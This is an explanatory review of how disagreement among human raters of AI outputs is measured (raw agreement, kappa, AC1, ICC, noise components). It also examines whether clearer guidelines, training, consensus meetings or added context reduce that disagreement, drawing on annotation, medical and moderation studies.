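# Which task properties predict that human overseers will disagree about quality

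## What disagreement between overseers is and how it is measured

Overseers are people who judge an AI system's outputs so that developers can train the system, test it or approve what it produces. They often disagree. One doctor may pass a medical answer that another fails, or two annotators may prefer different replies from the same pair of chatbot replies. Such disagreement is rare on some tasks but affects a large share of the outputs on others. A developer who could predict which tasks produce frequent disagreement would know how far to trust a single person's judgement and where additional opinions are worth the money.

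Much of the evidence comes from fields that faced the problem before AI developers did, mainly language annotation, medicine and content moderation. In these studies, a rater is anyone who gives a judgement, such as an annotator, doctor or moderator. An item is the single thing a rater judges, such as an answer, image, patient record or post.

### Where judgements enter, and what a single label hides

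A large part of AI training runs on preference pairs. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and says which response is better. Developers collect thousands of these choices and fit a reward model to them, a second model that scores outputs while the chatbot trains. In the widely used Bradley-Terry version, the reward model gives each response a number $r$, and the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

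$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Training shifts the numbers until these probabilities fit the annotators' choices, and the chatbot then learns to produce responses with high numbers.

Graders can instead use a rubric, a written list of criteria, and mark each criterion as met or not met. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 such marks, made by 186 physicians for HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots. Developers also turn rubric marks directly into training rewards, a practice that *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) examines.

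An approval is simpler still, a single yes or no on one output. In *BanTMedQA*, Ahmed, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) built a test for medical chatbots from 2,000 questions that people in Bangladesh had posted in Facebook groups. Doctors wrote the reference answers, two other doctors independently approved or rejected each one, and only answers that both approved went into the test.

In all three settings, developers commonly end up with one label per item. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, note that the major public preference datasets either have a single annotator per pair or merge several annotators' votes into a consensus. Majority voting gives a 3–1 split the same label as a unanimous 4–0 vote. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, measured the effect of merging on HelpSteer2, where three to five annotators scored each response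 from 1 to 5. A reward model trained on the merged scores put the two responses 1.57 points apart on average when no annotator had rejected the majority's choice, and still 1.34 points apart when annotators strongly preferred opposite responses. The gap was 0.86 on pairs that the majority called a tie. Annotators made opposed judgements on 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and about 39% of pairs in a second dataset, MultiPref, so such a reward model trains the chatbot to clearly favour one response on many questions where its overseers did not agree on one.

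Collecting only one vote causes a different problem. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compares three AI judges with human votes on 2,351 contests between chatbots, each decided by a single user. All three AI judges contradicted the user in 15.8% of contests, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements with the user were independent. One vote per contest is not enough to determine whether the AI judges share a bias or the user made an unusual choice that any competent judge would have contradicted.

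Rating forms that require a single answer can create disagreement. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) distinguishes the set of options a rater would accept from the one option the rater picks when forced to choose. Two raters who would both accept either of two answers can pick different ones and be recorded as disagreeing.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, proposed the term "human label variation" for differences between labels that are all plausible, whether because the item is ambiguous, the rater is unsure, the raters really disagree or several answers are correct. Plank preferred "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the competing views cannot all hold. The term excludes errors, such as slips of attention. In practice, errors and plausible differences produce the same split votes, so "disagreement" is the more convenient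 word for what can be counted, which is any difference between raters' judgements, whatever its cause.

Sometimes a single decision is unavoidable, as in Xu and colleagues' example of courts, which issue one binding ruling and keep the dissents on file. A developer can also keep annotators' dissenting votes on file at very little cost, if it has paid for more than one vote per item.

### Agreement, kappa and intraclass correlation

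The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same judgement:

$$P_o = \frac{\text{items with matching judgements}}{\text{all items}}$$

One minus this is the disagreement rate. With more than two raters the term gets slippery, because one can count either split items or disagreeing pairs of raters. For an item that $n$ raters mark as pass or fail, Borgohain and Mariathas give the share of rater pairs who disagree as

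$$D = \frac{2\,n_{\text{pass}}\,n_{\text{fail}}}{n(n-1)}$$

The pairwise disagreement rate is the share of rater pairs who give different verdicts on an item. It is 0.4 when five raters split 4–1 and 0.6 when they split 3–2, while a plain count of split items treats the two cases alike. The plain count also rises with the number of raters. If each rater independently passes a random 90% of answers, two raters split on 18% of answers and five raters on 41%, though the pairwise rate is 18% in both cases.

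Real data also give different disagreement rates depending on what is counted. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* reports three repeated verdicts on each combination of prompt, response and criterion, and all three matched in 96.19% of cases. The disagreement rate could therefore be reported as 3.81% (the share of cases that split), 2.54% (the share of verdict pairs that disagree) or 1.27% (the share of single verdicts that differ from their majority).

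Raw agreement has another weakness, which is that raters who answered at random would still match some of the time. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. If one rater passes a share $a$ of the items and the other passes a share $b$, then $P_e = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is at chance level, and negative when it is below chance.

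Suppose two graders read the same 100 answers and agree on 80 of them.

| | Each grader passes 50 | Each grader passes 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 40 | 80 |
| Only the first passes | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second passes | 10 | 10 |
| Both fail | 40 | 0 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |

In the left column, chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.60. In the right column, chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.82)/0.18, or about −0.11. Kappa is negative there because the lenient graders failed twenty answers between them and never the same one. If their job was to catch bad answers, that is a very poor result, which can't be seen from the 80% raw agreement alone.

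BanTMedQA is a real example of almost exactly this. The doctors approved answers 95% of the time and agreed with each other on 90.4% of answers, but kappa was −0.011. Ahmed and colleagues regard kappa as uninformative when labels are this lopsided, so they also report Gwet's AC1, an alternative coefficient, which was 0.894. AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement as $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average share of passes, so lopsided labels make the estimate small instead of large. In the worked example, AC1 is 0.60 in the left column and 0.76 in the right.

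Statisticians have not settled which treatment is correct. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) describes Gwet's objection that kappa's chance term treats every rating as if the rater had assigned it at random. Kraemer and colleagues think a low kappa in such samples is not a flaw, because high reliability is hard to reach when the items are very similar. For oversight, the BanTMedQA counts seem to support Kraemer's view. Of the 196 answers that at least one doctor rejected, both doctors rejected only 4, and chance alone would have produced about 5. AC1 is high there because the doctors mostly approve, so a developer can learn little from it about whether two doctors would catch the same bad answer.

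*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) describes Cicchetti and Feinstein's 1990 remedy of reporting agreement on passes and on failures separately. For BanTMedQA, agreement works out to 95% on passes and 4% on failures.

Kappa can also be higher for raters who differ more in overall leniency, even when they agree equally often. In two tables from Shankar and Bangdiwala, the raters agree on 60 of 100 items. Kappa is 0.13 when one rater passes 60 items and the other 70, but 0.26 when one passes 60 and the other 30.

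For these reasons, figures from different studies are not directly comparable. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a concordance of 75.3% for pathologists reading breast biopsies and a kappa of 0.28 for diagnosing major depression. A reader cannot tell from these two numbers alone which group disagrees more. Even two kappas are hard to compare unless the labels were about equally common in both studies. Comparisons within one study, with the same raters, scale and measure, are much more reliable.

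When raters give scores on a scale, researchers usually turn to the intraclass correlation, or ICC. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, start from a model in which the score that rater $j$ gives item $i$ is a sum:

$$x_{ij} = \mu + r_i + c_j + rc_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

The overall average is $\mu$. The item's own quality adds $r_i$, the rater's general leniency adds $c_j$, the rater's particular reaction to that item adds $rc_{ij}$, and $e_{ij}$ is whatever remains. Each term has a variance, and the ICC is the items' share of the total:

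$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_c^2 + \sigma_{rc}^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

This is the absolute-agreement version. A consistency version leaves $\sigma_c^2$ out of the denominator, which suits a developer who needs only a ranking and does not mind that some raters are harsher throughout. If the item variance is 4, the leniency variance is 2 and the last two terms sum to 2, the agreement ICC is 0.50 and the consistency ICC is 0.67. If the same raters score a more uniform batch of items, with a variance of 1, the agreement ICC drops to 0.20 even though the raters have not changed. Some researchers also use "ICC" for the share of variance that comes from another source, such as the raters.

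### Level, pattern and occasion noise

The terms in that equation have counterparts in psychology. In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be identical. Level noise is variation in raters' general leniency. Pattern noise comes from a rater's particular reactions to particular items. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024) illustrates both with cancer doctors who outline the region to irradiate. One doctor may consistently draw larger regions than a colleague (level noise), or may differ from colleagues only on certain kinds of tumour (pattern noise). Occasion noise is the same rater's inconsistency over time, caused by tiredness, time pressure or mood. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of an employee's performance rating relates to actual performance, and that the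 rest is noise of these kinds.

The book's formula is

$$\text{system noise}^2 = \text{level noise}^2 + \text{pattern noise}^2$$

with occasion noise counted inside pattern noise. Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, label the other part, which recurs whenever the rater meets that sort of case, stable pattern noise. The three-way division into level, pattern and occasion noise keeps "pattern" for this stable part.

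Level noise is easy to measure. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) averages each rater's judgements across items, then takes the standard deviation of those averages. It also found that noise in the labels could shift ChatGPT's measured performance by more than 4 percent and human test-takers' by almost 10 percent.

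Pattern noise and occasion noise are harder to separate. A doctor who fails an answer that colleagues pass may always dislike answers of that sort, or may have been tired. When each rater rates each item only once, each rating leaves one residual for two unknowns, $rc_{ij}$ and $e_{ij}$, so Liljequist and colleagues combine them into one term. To separate them, the same person has to judge the same item again, ideally after forgetting the first judgement.

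Few studies ask raters to score the same item twice. In one that did, *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six annotators rescored some of their images after five months. Their new scores correlated with their old ones at 0.788, while scores from different annotators correlated at 0.673. So a fair part of the difference between two annotators, though not all of it, comes from each annotator's own inconsistency. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites a study of four language tasks in which annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time. This is most likely with borderline items, and *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) notes that the same rater may label a borderline-toxic comment differently the second time. A developer who sees two raters disagree on a quarter of the items therefore cannot conclude that they hold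 different views without knowing how often each rater would disagree with themselves.

Estimates of level noise vary widely between studies. In HealthBench, Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4% of the variance in met/not-met marks to the physician, 15.8% to the criterion, and the remaining 81.8% to pattern noise plus occasion noise. This probably overstates the noise, because their model has no term for the individual case and the remainder therefore also includes real differences between good and bad answers.

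*Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (Ward, Jones and Bornmann, 2026) reports very different results from 239,521 ratings that experts gave to published biomedical papers. The experts' general severity accounted for 26% of the variance and the papers themselves for 18%. When Ward and colleagues modelled each expert as weighing attributes such as novelty differently, severity accounted for 11.5%, the individual weightings for 49.5%, and papers and journals together for 7%. Shuffling the attributes at random cut the weightings' share to 0.6%, so the model's flexibility alone does not explain their large share. However, the dataset has barely more than one rating per paper, and the experts assigned the attributes themselves, so an attribute may partly record the same reaction as the rating. The scale also runs only from "good" to "exceptional", which limits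 how much the papers' ratings can differ.

The form of the question may well explain the contrast, since a rater's leniency has less room to affect a score on a narrow criterion than a rating of overall quality. The two studies also differ in their raters, their scales and the range of quality among the items rated, and these differences could also contribute.

### Task, item, rater and interaction

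Predicting disagreement requires knowing whether it comes from the task, the item, the rater or a combination of these. Task properties are the same for every item, such as the wording of the instructions, the number of points on the scale, and whether raters ever learn the outcomes. Item properties vary within a task. For example, one answer may be borderline, or one patient record may lack a test result. Rater properties include leniency, training and political views. An interaction depends on a combination, as when a cardiologist is strict about heart drugs and relaxed about everything else.

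Xu and Jurgens sort the causes in much the same way, into data, task and annotator factors. They stress that these factors combine, so the same text can be clear under one set of labels and ambiguous under another. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) builds a statistical model from this division. In its case study, stable habits of individual annotators and consistent relations between particular annotators played a large part in the disagreement, and ambiguous items did not dominate. This makes disagreement harder to predict from the text alone.

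A task property can also predict overseers' verdicts without predicting whether they disagree. In HealthBench, the criterion being judged accounts for 15.8% of the variance in whether a physician marks it as met, but only 3.6–6.9% of the variance in whether physicians disagree. Some criteria are harder to meet than others, and physicians can agree that an answer fails to meet them.

Disagreement has four competing explanations. The first is that rules are loose and raters make mistakes. *VariErr NLI* (2024), a study of language annotation, gives this some support because it found errors frequently hidden among legitimate differences. The second is that information is missing, so the instructions or the item leave open what a good answer would be. The third is that raters have different tastes and values, and would go on disagreeing even with perfect instructions and all the facts. The fourth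 is that raters who never find out how their judgements turned out have nothing to pull them towards a common standard.

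## The view that clearer rules, training and discussion remove disagreement

The simplest explanation for disagreement between raters is measurement error. On this view, every answer has a correct grade, and when two raters grade it differently, at least one of them has misread the answer or the instructions, or the instructions were unclear. A developer can then remove the disagreement by writing clearer rules, training the raters and having them discuss the cases they disagree on.

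Clearer rules, training and discussion do remove disagreement on some tasks. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) give the example of counting how often a name occurs in a document. Only one count is correct, so a rater who reports a different one has miscounted. They attribute such "noise" to inattention, unclear guidelines, and mistakes by participants or the people running the study, and add that long or complicated tasks cause errors through fatigue. They recommend practice rounds with feedback, short sittings, and a small pilot whose disagreements show where the instructions fail.

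Xu and Jurgens also attribute disagreement to interface design, the order in which items appear, and annotators who pick whatever labels earn them the most money. If this view is right, disagreement should be higher on tasks with undefined criteria, many scale points, long texts or an awkward interface.

Using fewer scale points reduces disagreement partly through arithmetic. Suppose two graders score answers from 1 to 10 and always differ by exactly one point, so they disagree on every answer. If they only had to say whether an answer scores above 5, they would disagree only when one gave it a 5 and the other a 6. If the nine possible pairs of neighbouring scores are equally common, disagreement falls from 100% of answers to 11%, although neither grader has changed their mind. The developer, however, can no longer tell a 6 from a 10. Disagreement also falls much less if most answers lie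 close to the pass mark.

### Separating errors from legitimate differences

*VariErr NLI* tries to tell mistakes from legitimate differences by asking the same people twice. The task was natural language inference, in which a rater reads a premise and says whether a second sentence is true, false or undetermined. Four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label they chose. At least a month later, each annotator read all the anonymized explanations for every item, including their own, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if nobody who gave it still accepted their own explanation.

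By this test, 188 of the 500 items (37.6%) had at least one error. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa but allows several raters and several labels per item. Alpha was 0.35 for the original labels and 0.50 after the researchers dropped every explanation that its own writer had rejected. When they instead kept only explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted, alpha was 0.69. Removing whatever most colleagues reject will nearly always raise agreement, so this last figure is less impressive than it looks. Even so, the items still had an average of 1.28 different labels each, down from 1.76, so much of the variation remained.

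The items behind the 37.6% came from a pool on which earlier annotators had already disagreed, so the figure is not an error rate for ordinary data. Annotators can also disagree about whether a label is an error or a legitimate difference. One premise was that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the hypothesis was that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction, then rejected that reasoning in the second round. *VariErr NLI* counts the label as an error, although two of the other three annotators found the reasoning acceptable.

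Retractions are also hard to interpret because annotators read their colleagues' reasoning in the same sitting in which they judged their own. A retraction may mean that the annotator had made a mistake, or that a colleague's argument was persuasive. *RITE* (2026), a test of AI shopping agents, handles this by having people label the agents' runs blind and then review them with rationales visible. It treats the blind labels as the main evidence because the rationales may sway people. Asking twice is also time-consuming, as the two rounds took each annotator about 41 hours for 500 short items. *EVADE* (2025) examines whether language models could write and check the explanations instead.

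*From Ground Truth to Measurement* used the same 500 items to test which properties are associated with error, and the results depend on how error is defined. When an error meant a departure from the consensus label, the odds of error were nine times higher on ambiguous items, and sentence length made no detectable difference. The ambiguity result is partly circular, because the researchers identified ambiguous items from the annotations themselves. When an error meant a label that the annotator later rejected, the odds were lower on ambiguous items (an odds ratio of 0.68) and slightly higher on longer sentences, although the effect of length was no longer statistically clear once the model included ambiguity.

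One plausible explanation is that people disagree about ambiguous sentences and stand by their answers, while longer text gives them more chances to make mistakes. But the sentences in this dataset are short, so the result provides little evidence about how raters would judge a ten-page report.

### What guidelines do

The clearest evidence that written rules reduce disagreement comes from a hate speech experiment in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021). Annotators who were asked "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" reached a kappa of 0.20. A second group, who used detailed guidelines to judge whether a post met the criteria for hate speech, reached 0.78. A control group without the detailed guidelines reached only 0.15, so the written criteria seem to explain the higher agreement.

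The guidelines replaced the annotators' own definitions of hatefulness with somebody else's. The annotators' personal opinions presumably still differed as much as those in the group that was asked only for opinions. A platform that wants moderators to enforce its policy needs this kind of agreement, but a developer who wants to know what users find hateful would learn very little from the 0.78.

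Pursuing agreement can also make a measurement less valid. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of UCLA researchers who sorted television programmes by violence and concentrated on getting their coders to agree. The coders did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

Definitions and training do not always produce agreement either. In a survey, Kraus and Kroll asked people whether each of 50 questions to a chatbot called for a subjective or value-based response. Participants got definitions of both terms, a worked example and a practice question. The researchers excluded six people who failed an attention check, but agreement among the remaining 80 was still low, with an alpha of 0.21. The questions were hard cases, chosen because two automatic filters disagreed on them, but carelessness is not a good explanation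 for such low agreement.

Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared seven annotation tasks in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*. They adapted guidelines from commercial work and collected five independent labels for each of 1,500 items per task. The results look at first like evidence against guidelines. The last column shows Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

| Task | Guideline length (characters) | Average item length (characters) | Categories | Items on which at least 4 of 5 agree | Fleiss' kappa |
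|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying social texts | 27,529 | 2,700 | 15 | 44.8% | 0.45 |
| Judging how identifiable an image is | 12,487 | image | 3 | 62.3% | 0.59 |
| Classifying bills | 9,236 | 160 | 31 | 86.1% | 0.84 |
| Classifying images | 7,668 | image | 24 | 82.5% | 0.81 |
| Marking medical terms | 4,624 | 261 | 22 | 61.1% | not applicable |
| Judging disease privacy | 4,499 | 22 | 2 | 80.1% | 0.39 |
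| Matching images to text | 3,907 | 32 | 3 | 89.9% | 0.56 |

The task with the longest guideline has by far the lowest raw agreement. The disease privacy task has the lowest kappa, with a short guideline and two categories that produce a lot of agreement by chance.

More importantly, the comparison is between different tasks, and nobody labelled the same items with both a short guideline and a long one. The social texts are about ten times as long as the next longest items and cover open-ended subjects. A company probably writes 27,000 characters of rules because the categories are hard to tell apart. Without a guideline, agreement on the social texts might have been even lower.

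The table is evidence against the prediction that more options mean more disagreement. Annotators reached the highest kappa when sorting bills into 31 categories, and disagreed much more often when choosing among three options for image identifiability. Adjacent scores on a scale are easy to confuse, whereas kinds of purchase can be easy to tell apart even when there are 31 of them.

Before the main round, Ke and colleagues also had all ten annotators label about 50 items per task, answered their questions and revised the guidelines. They conclude that the remaining disagreement reflects real difficulty rather than unclear rules, partly because five annotators almost never gave five different labels. This argument is weak because five different labels are impossible in a task with two or three categories, and a gap in the rules usually splits people between two plausible options.

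One of their own examples is a bill from a tea house. The rules put beverages under food and dining, and leisure venues under culture and leisure, and the annotators split 3–2. One more sentence in the guideline, assigning tea houses to either category, would have settled the matter. Clearer rules can remove this kind of disagreement, even though it's not clear that anyone made an error.

### Consensus meetings

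*Intergrader Agreement on Qualitative and Quantitative Assessment of Diabetic Retinopathy Severity* (Riotto, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the better results for training and discussion. Pairs of eye doctors graded photographs of retinas damaged by diabetes. They reviewed the scoring criteria with a senior consultant, practised on ten images and then graded independently. They met weekly for eight weeks to discuss the images they had graded differently, and a senior specialist decided where necessary. At the end, kappa was 0.91 for severity on the standard international scale and 0.89 on a more detailed one.

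Agreement was 0.60 and 0.63 before the meetings, so it rose considerably. The gain was largest in the middle of the international scale, where kappa for the "severe" grade below the final stage rose from 0.60 to 0.88. For the mildest and the most advanced disease, kappa was already 0.90 before the meetings.

It is less certain how much of the rise in agreement the meetings caused. The earlier figures come from 42 comparisons and the later ones from 100, and no control group of doctors kept grading without meetings. The doctors also graded disputed images again after discussing them, so some of the final agreement may come from remembering what they had decided.

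The same doctors agreed much less when measuring the loss of small blood vessels. They outlined the affected areas by hand on a second kind of image, an angiogram, and the researchers calculated what share of the retina each doctor had marked. The ICC was 0.49. Riotto and colleagues give no earlier figure for this measurement, so we cannot tell how the meetings affected agreement.

The doctors had a definition to follow, which was to mark areas as dark as the small vessel-free patch at the centre of the retina. The angiograms were also readable, since kappa reached 1.00 on the same type of image for the yes-or-no question of whether most of the damage lay towards the edge of the retina. Drawing an exact boundary appears to be the hard part. The two gradings of an eye differed by an average of 0.12 in the same direction, which is large compared with the average affected share of 0.21. A constant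 gap is level noise, and a stricter rule on where to draw the edge might well remove it.

Some of the figures are probably also low because the ICC falls when items are similar. In two of the inner rings of the retina, the doctors marked only 4% and 8% of the area as affected, and the ICC was about 0.05.

### Disputes that discussion settles and disputes that it does not

Sleep specialists often disagree, and *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019) examines which of their disputes can be resolved. The researchers divided 36 experts into twelve panels of three and gave each panel one patient's overnight recording. The experts first worked alone, assigning every 30-second window to one of five sleep stages. The panel members then took turns reviewing all the disputed windows over three rounds. Reviewers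 saw the others' votes and reasons under pseudonyms, chose a stage again, and had to support their choice with at least one of 36 rules from the field's guideline.

The three experts were trained and already working from a common rulebook, but they initially disagreed on 4,543 of 10,349 windows (44%). After three rounds, discussion had settled 63% of these disputes, leaving 1,667 windows (16% of the total) unresolved.

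Schaekermann and colleagues then fitted one statistical model of whether a panel disagreed at first and another of whether the disagreement lasted. The models' coefficients convert to the odds ratios below, where 2 means the odds double.

| Property | Initial disagreement | Dispute stays unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Panel members differ in experience | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Only some members filtered out certain frequencies | 1.7 | 2.3 |
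| Only some members rescaled the signals | 1.2 | no clear effect |
| Patient has Parkinson's disease | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Signal contains many frequencies | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Signal changes a lot within the window | no clear effect | 1.7 |

The properties that cause initial disagreement are not always the ones that make it hard to resolve. Experts who had scaled the signals differently saw different pictures of the same data, but this stopped mattering once they discussed the case. In an early trial with three technologists, changing the display settings sometimes produced consensus without further argument. The measurement view predicts disputes of this kind. Signals with many frequencies also caused more disagreement at first, but the experts resolved those disputes more easily than others. When the signal changed during the 30-second window, the experts were no more likely to disagree at first,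 but their disputes were harder to resolve, possibly because such a window contains parts of two stages and the rules allow only one label.

These estimates are less certain than they appear from the number of windows, because experience varies only between the twelve panels and only three of the patients had Parkinson's disease. If the members of one panel were unusually prone to disagree, their patient's illness would look like a cause of disagreement.

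By far the strongest predictor of a lasting dispute was that panel members cited different features of the signal. When only some of them mentioned slow waves, the odds that the dispute would last were more than 150 times higher. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the experts cited those features to justify their votes during the same three rounds, and people who keep voting for different stages will naturally cite different rules. The finding is useful for deciding which parts of the guideline to rewrite, but not for identifying in advance which windows will cause lasting disputes.

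Resolving a disagreement also does not guarantee that the result is correct. The experts could see how their colleagues had voted, and some may have deferred to them. Adjudication lowered the share of the night counted as REM sleep, a figure that doctors use in diagnosis and treatment. There was no independent way to know the true sleep stage, so the study cannot establish whether the new figures were better.

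### Agreement within a group and between groups

Each sleep panel was given a different recording, so nobody knows whether a second panel would have reached the same consensus on it. Research on hospital records has tested whether a second panel reaches the same consensus as the first.

Doctors who review medical records to judge the quality of care have long tried to standardise the work. *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation* notes that reviews with fixed questions and predefined criteria ought to be reliable, but that studies have found little evidence of this. It cites a meta-analysis of peer review with an average kappa of 0.31. Researchers therefore tend to add training and discussion. For *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, 67 experienced doctors received a day's training, written guidance and a structured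 form, and they discussed with an expert every death they thought might have been avoidable. These discussions can correct a reviewer who wrongly suspects that a death was avoidable, but nobody automatically rechecked the deaths that reviewers wrongly judged unavoidable.

In the direct test, 13 physicians reviewed the records of 95 patients who had suffered serious events in hospital, such as kidney failure or dangerously low potassium. The physicians first rated independently how far medical care had caused the event and how good the care had been. They then discussed their differences in pairs, cleared up factual misunderstandings and rated the record again.

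Discussion increased agreement within pairs much more than agreement between physicians from different pairs. The reliability of the judgement about cause, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.46 to 0.71 within pairs but only from 0.36 to 0.40 between physicians from different pairs. For overall quality of care, it rose from 0.35 to 0.58 within pairs and from 0.14 to 0.17 between them. Each pair had moved towards a shared opinion, but that opinion differed from pair to pair. Even before they discussed a record, partners agreed with each other more than with outsiders, probably because working together had already made their standards more alike.

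If discussion had mainly corrected oversights, the pairs should have moved closer to one another as well. A rough calculation shows how little they gained. Suppose that the figures are intraclass correlations for single ratings, and that each pair had just averaged its two original ratings of cause without talking. Averaging halves the part of the variation that is peculiar to one physician, so the expected reliability between pairs is

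$$\frac{0.36}{0.46 + \frac{1 - 0.46}{2}} \approx 0.49$$

That is higher than the 0.40 the physicians reached by discussion. For quality of care, the same calculation gives 0.21, compared with an actual 0.17. On these numbers, a hospital would have gotten ratings that were more reproducible across reviewers by averaging the physicians' ratings than by having them discuss the cases.

The same doubt applies to the retinal grades. The kappa of 0.91 measures agreement within one group of doctors, who met every week under one senior specialist. Doctors at another hospital could hold their own eight meetings and settle on a different boundary between moderate and severe disease. An AI developer can check for this by dividing its raters into groups that do not talk to each other and giving some of the same items to every group. If the groups differ, the developer still has to choose a standard and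 write it down, because new raters cannot follow an understanding that two colleagues reached in conversation.

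## The view that disagreement comes from missing information and open-ended tasks

Clear rules do not help a rater who lacks a fact on which the verdict depends. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot "Is coffee good for you?" An answer that praises antioxidants and alertness may suit most people but serve someone with high blood pressure poorly. Without knowing who asked, one rater may imagine a healthy user and pass the answer, while another imagines one with high blood pressure and fails it. Both would give the same verdict if they knew about the user's blood pressure.

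On this view, raters disagree because they make different assumptions about information the task leaves out. If so, they should converge once they have the missing fact, whereas the fact would make little difference if they merely had different tastes.

Such gaps are common. Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o sort 3,580 queries from five datasets that developers use to test chatbots, and a query could belong to several categories. GPT-4o classified about 18% as lacking essential information, as in "What is the best team in the league?", which leaves out the sport. It classified 19% as dependent on opinions or values and 76% as open-ended. Three language models agreed in classifying 1,881 of the queries (53%) as needing more context.

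### Three meanings of "open-ended"

"Open-ended" can describe at least three properties of a task. A request may have many acceptable answers, as when a user wants a metaphor about time. Raters forced to choose between two good answers can disagree even though the request is missing nothing. A request may also be unclear. "What is a transformer?" could be about electrical equipment or neural networks, and one more sentence from the user would settle which. Finally, the grading may require an unbounded search for faults, as when a reviewer must say whether anything is wrong with a long report. Reviewers who fully understand that request can still disagree because they looked for different problems.

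In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied queries with many acceptable answers. For 50 such queries, they collected 25 ratings of each of 750 responses and 25 votes on each of 500 pairs of responses. Raters often disagreed about which response was better, and on some pairs the votes were spread almost evenly over all the options. However, the study included no ratings of answers to closed questions, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement arose because the queries were open-ended.

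Some of the disagreement may have arisen because the responses were about equally good. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), a study of long AI-written answers, experts agreed substantially more when comparing three systems that clearly differed in quality than when comparing systems that were close. Raters should also disagree on a closed task if they have to choose between, for example, two correct proofs. Open-ended requests may produce more disagreement mainly because they produce more pairs of responses that are similar in quality.

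Graders can agree fairly well on an open-ended task if the question they answer is narrow. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), people who marked checklist items as pass or fail reached a kappa of 0.62. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), readers who compared model-written texts for psychological depth had an alpha of only 0.07. Both tasks left the AI a lot of freedom, but the graders with the narrower question agreed more. The size of the gap means little because the materials and measures differ. Missing facts probably don't explain the low alpha either, since the readers seem to have given different weights to the same qualities.

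### Ambiguous sentences

In language inference, the task used in *VariErr NLI*, annotators judge a hypothesis against a premise. This allows a cleaner test of the gap-filling view, because researchers can add information to a short text and ask the same question again.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, collected 50 ratings for each of 500 sentence pairs, on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". If raters were making random errors around one right answer, their ratings should form a single cluster. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted each pair's ratings with one bell curve and with a mixture of several, then checked which fit better predicted ten held-back ratings. Most pairs had only one cluster, but about 20% had a substantial second one, which generally helped to predict the held-back ratings.

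Raters may have disagreed because they imagined different situations, so Pavlick and Kwiatkowski ran a second experiment that varied the amount of context. They took sentences from Wikipedia and made each hypothesis by changing one word. Raters saw the two words alone, the two sentences, or the hypothesis with a full paragraph as the premise. The variance of the ratings rose with each increase in context, from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. In one example, most raters thought "boating" might or might not involve picnicking. After reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, many decided it did not, while a smaller group stayed neutral.

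This looks like direct evidence against the gap-filling view. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call it exploratory, partly because longer texts take more effort to rate, which could by itself increase the variance. But tiredness alone should not create separate clusters, and their measure of clustering rose from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences, with no detectable further increase for paragraphs (0.22). A more serious problem is that nobody had chosen the paragraphs to answer the question that divided the raters, so a paragraph could leave that question unanswered and raise new ones about what the writer meant.

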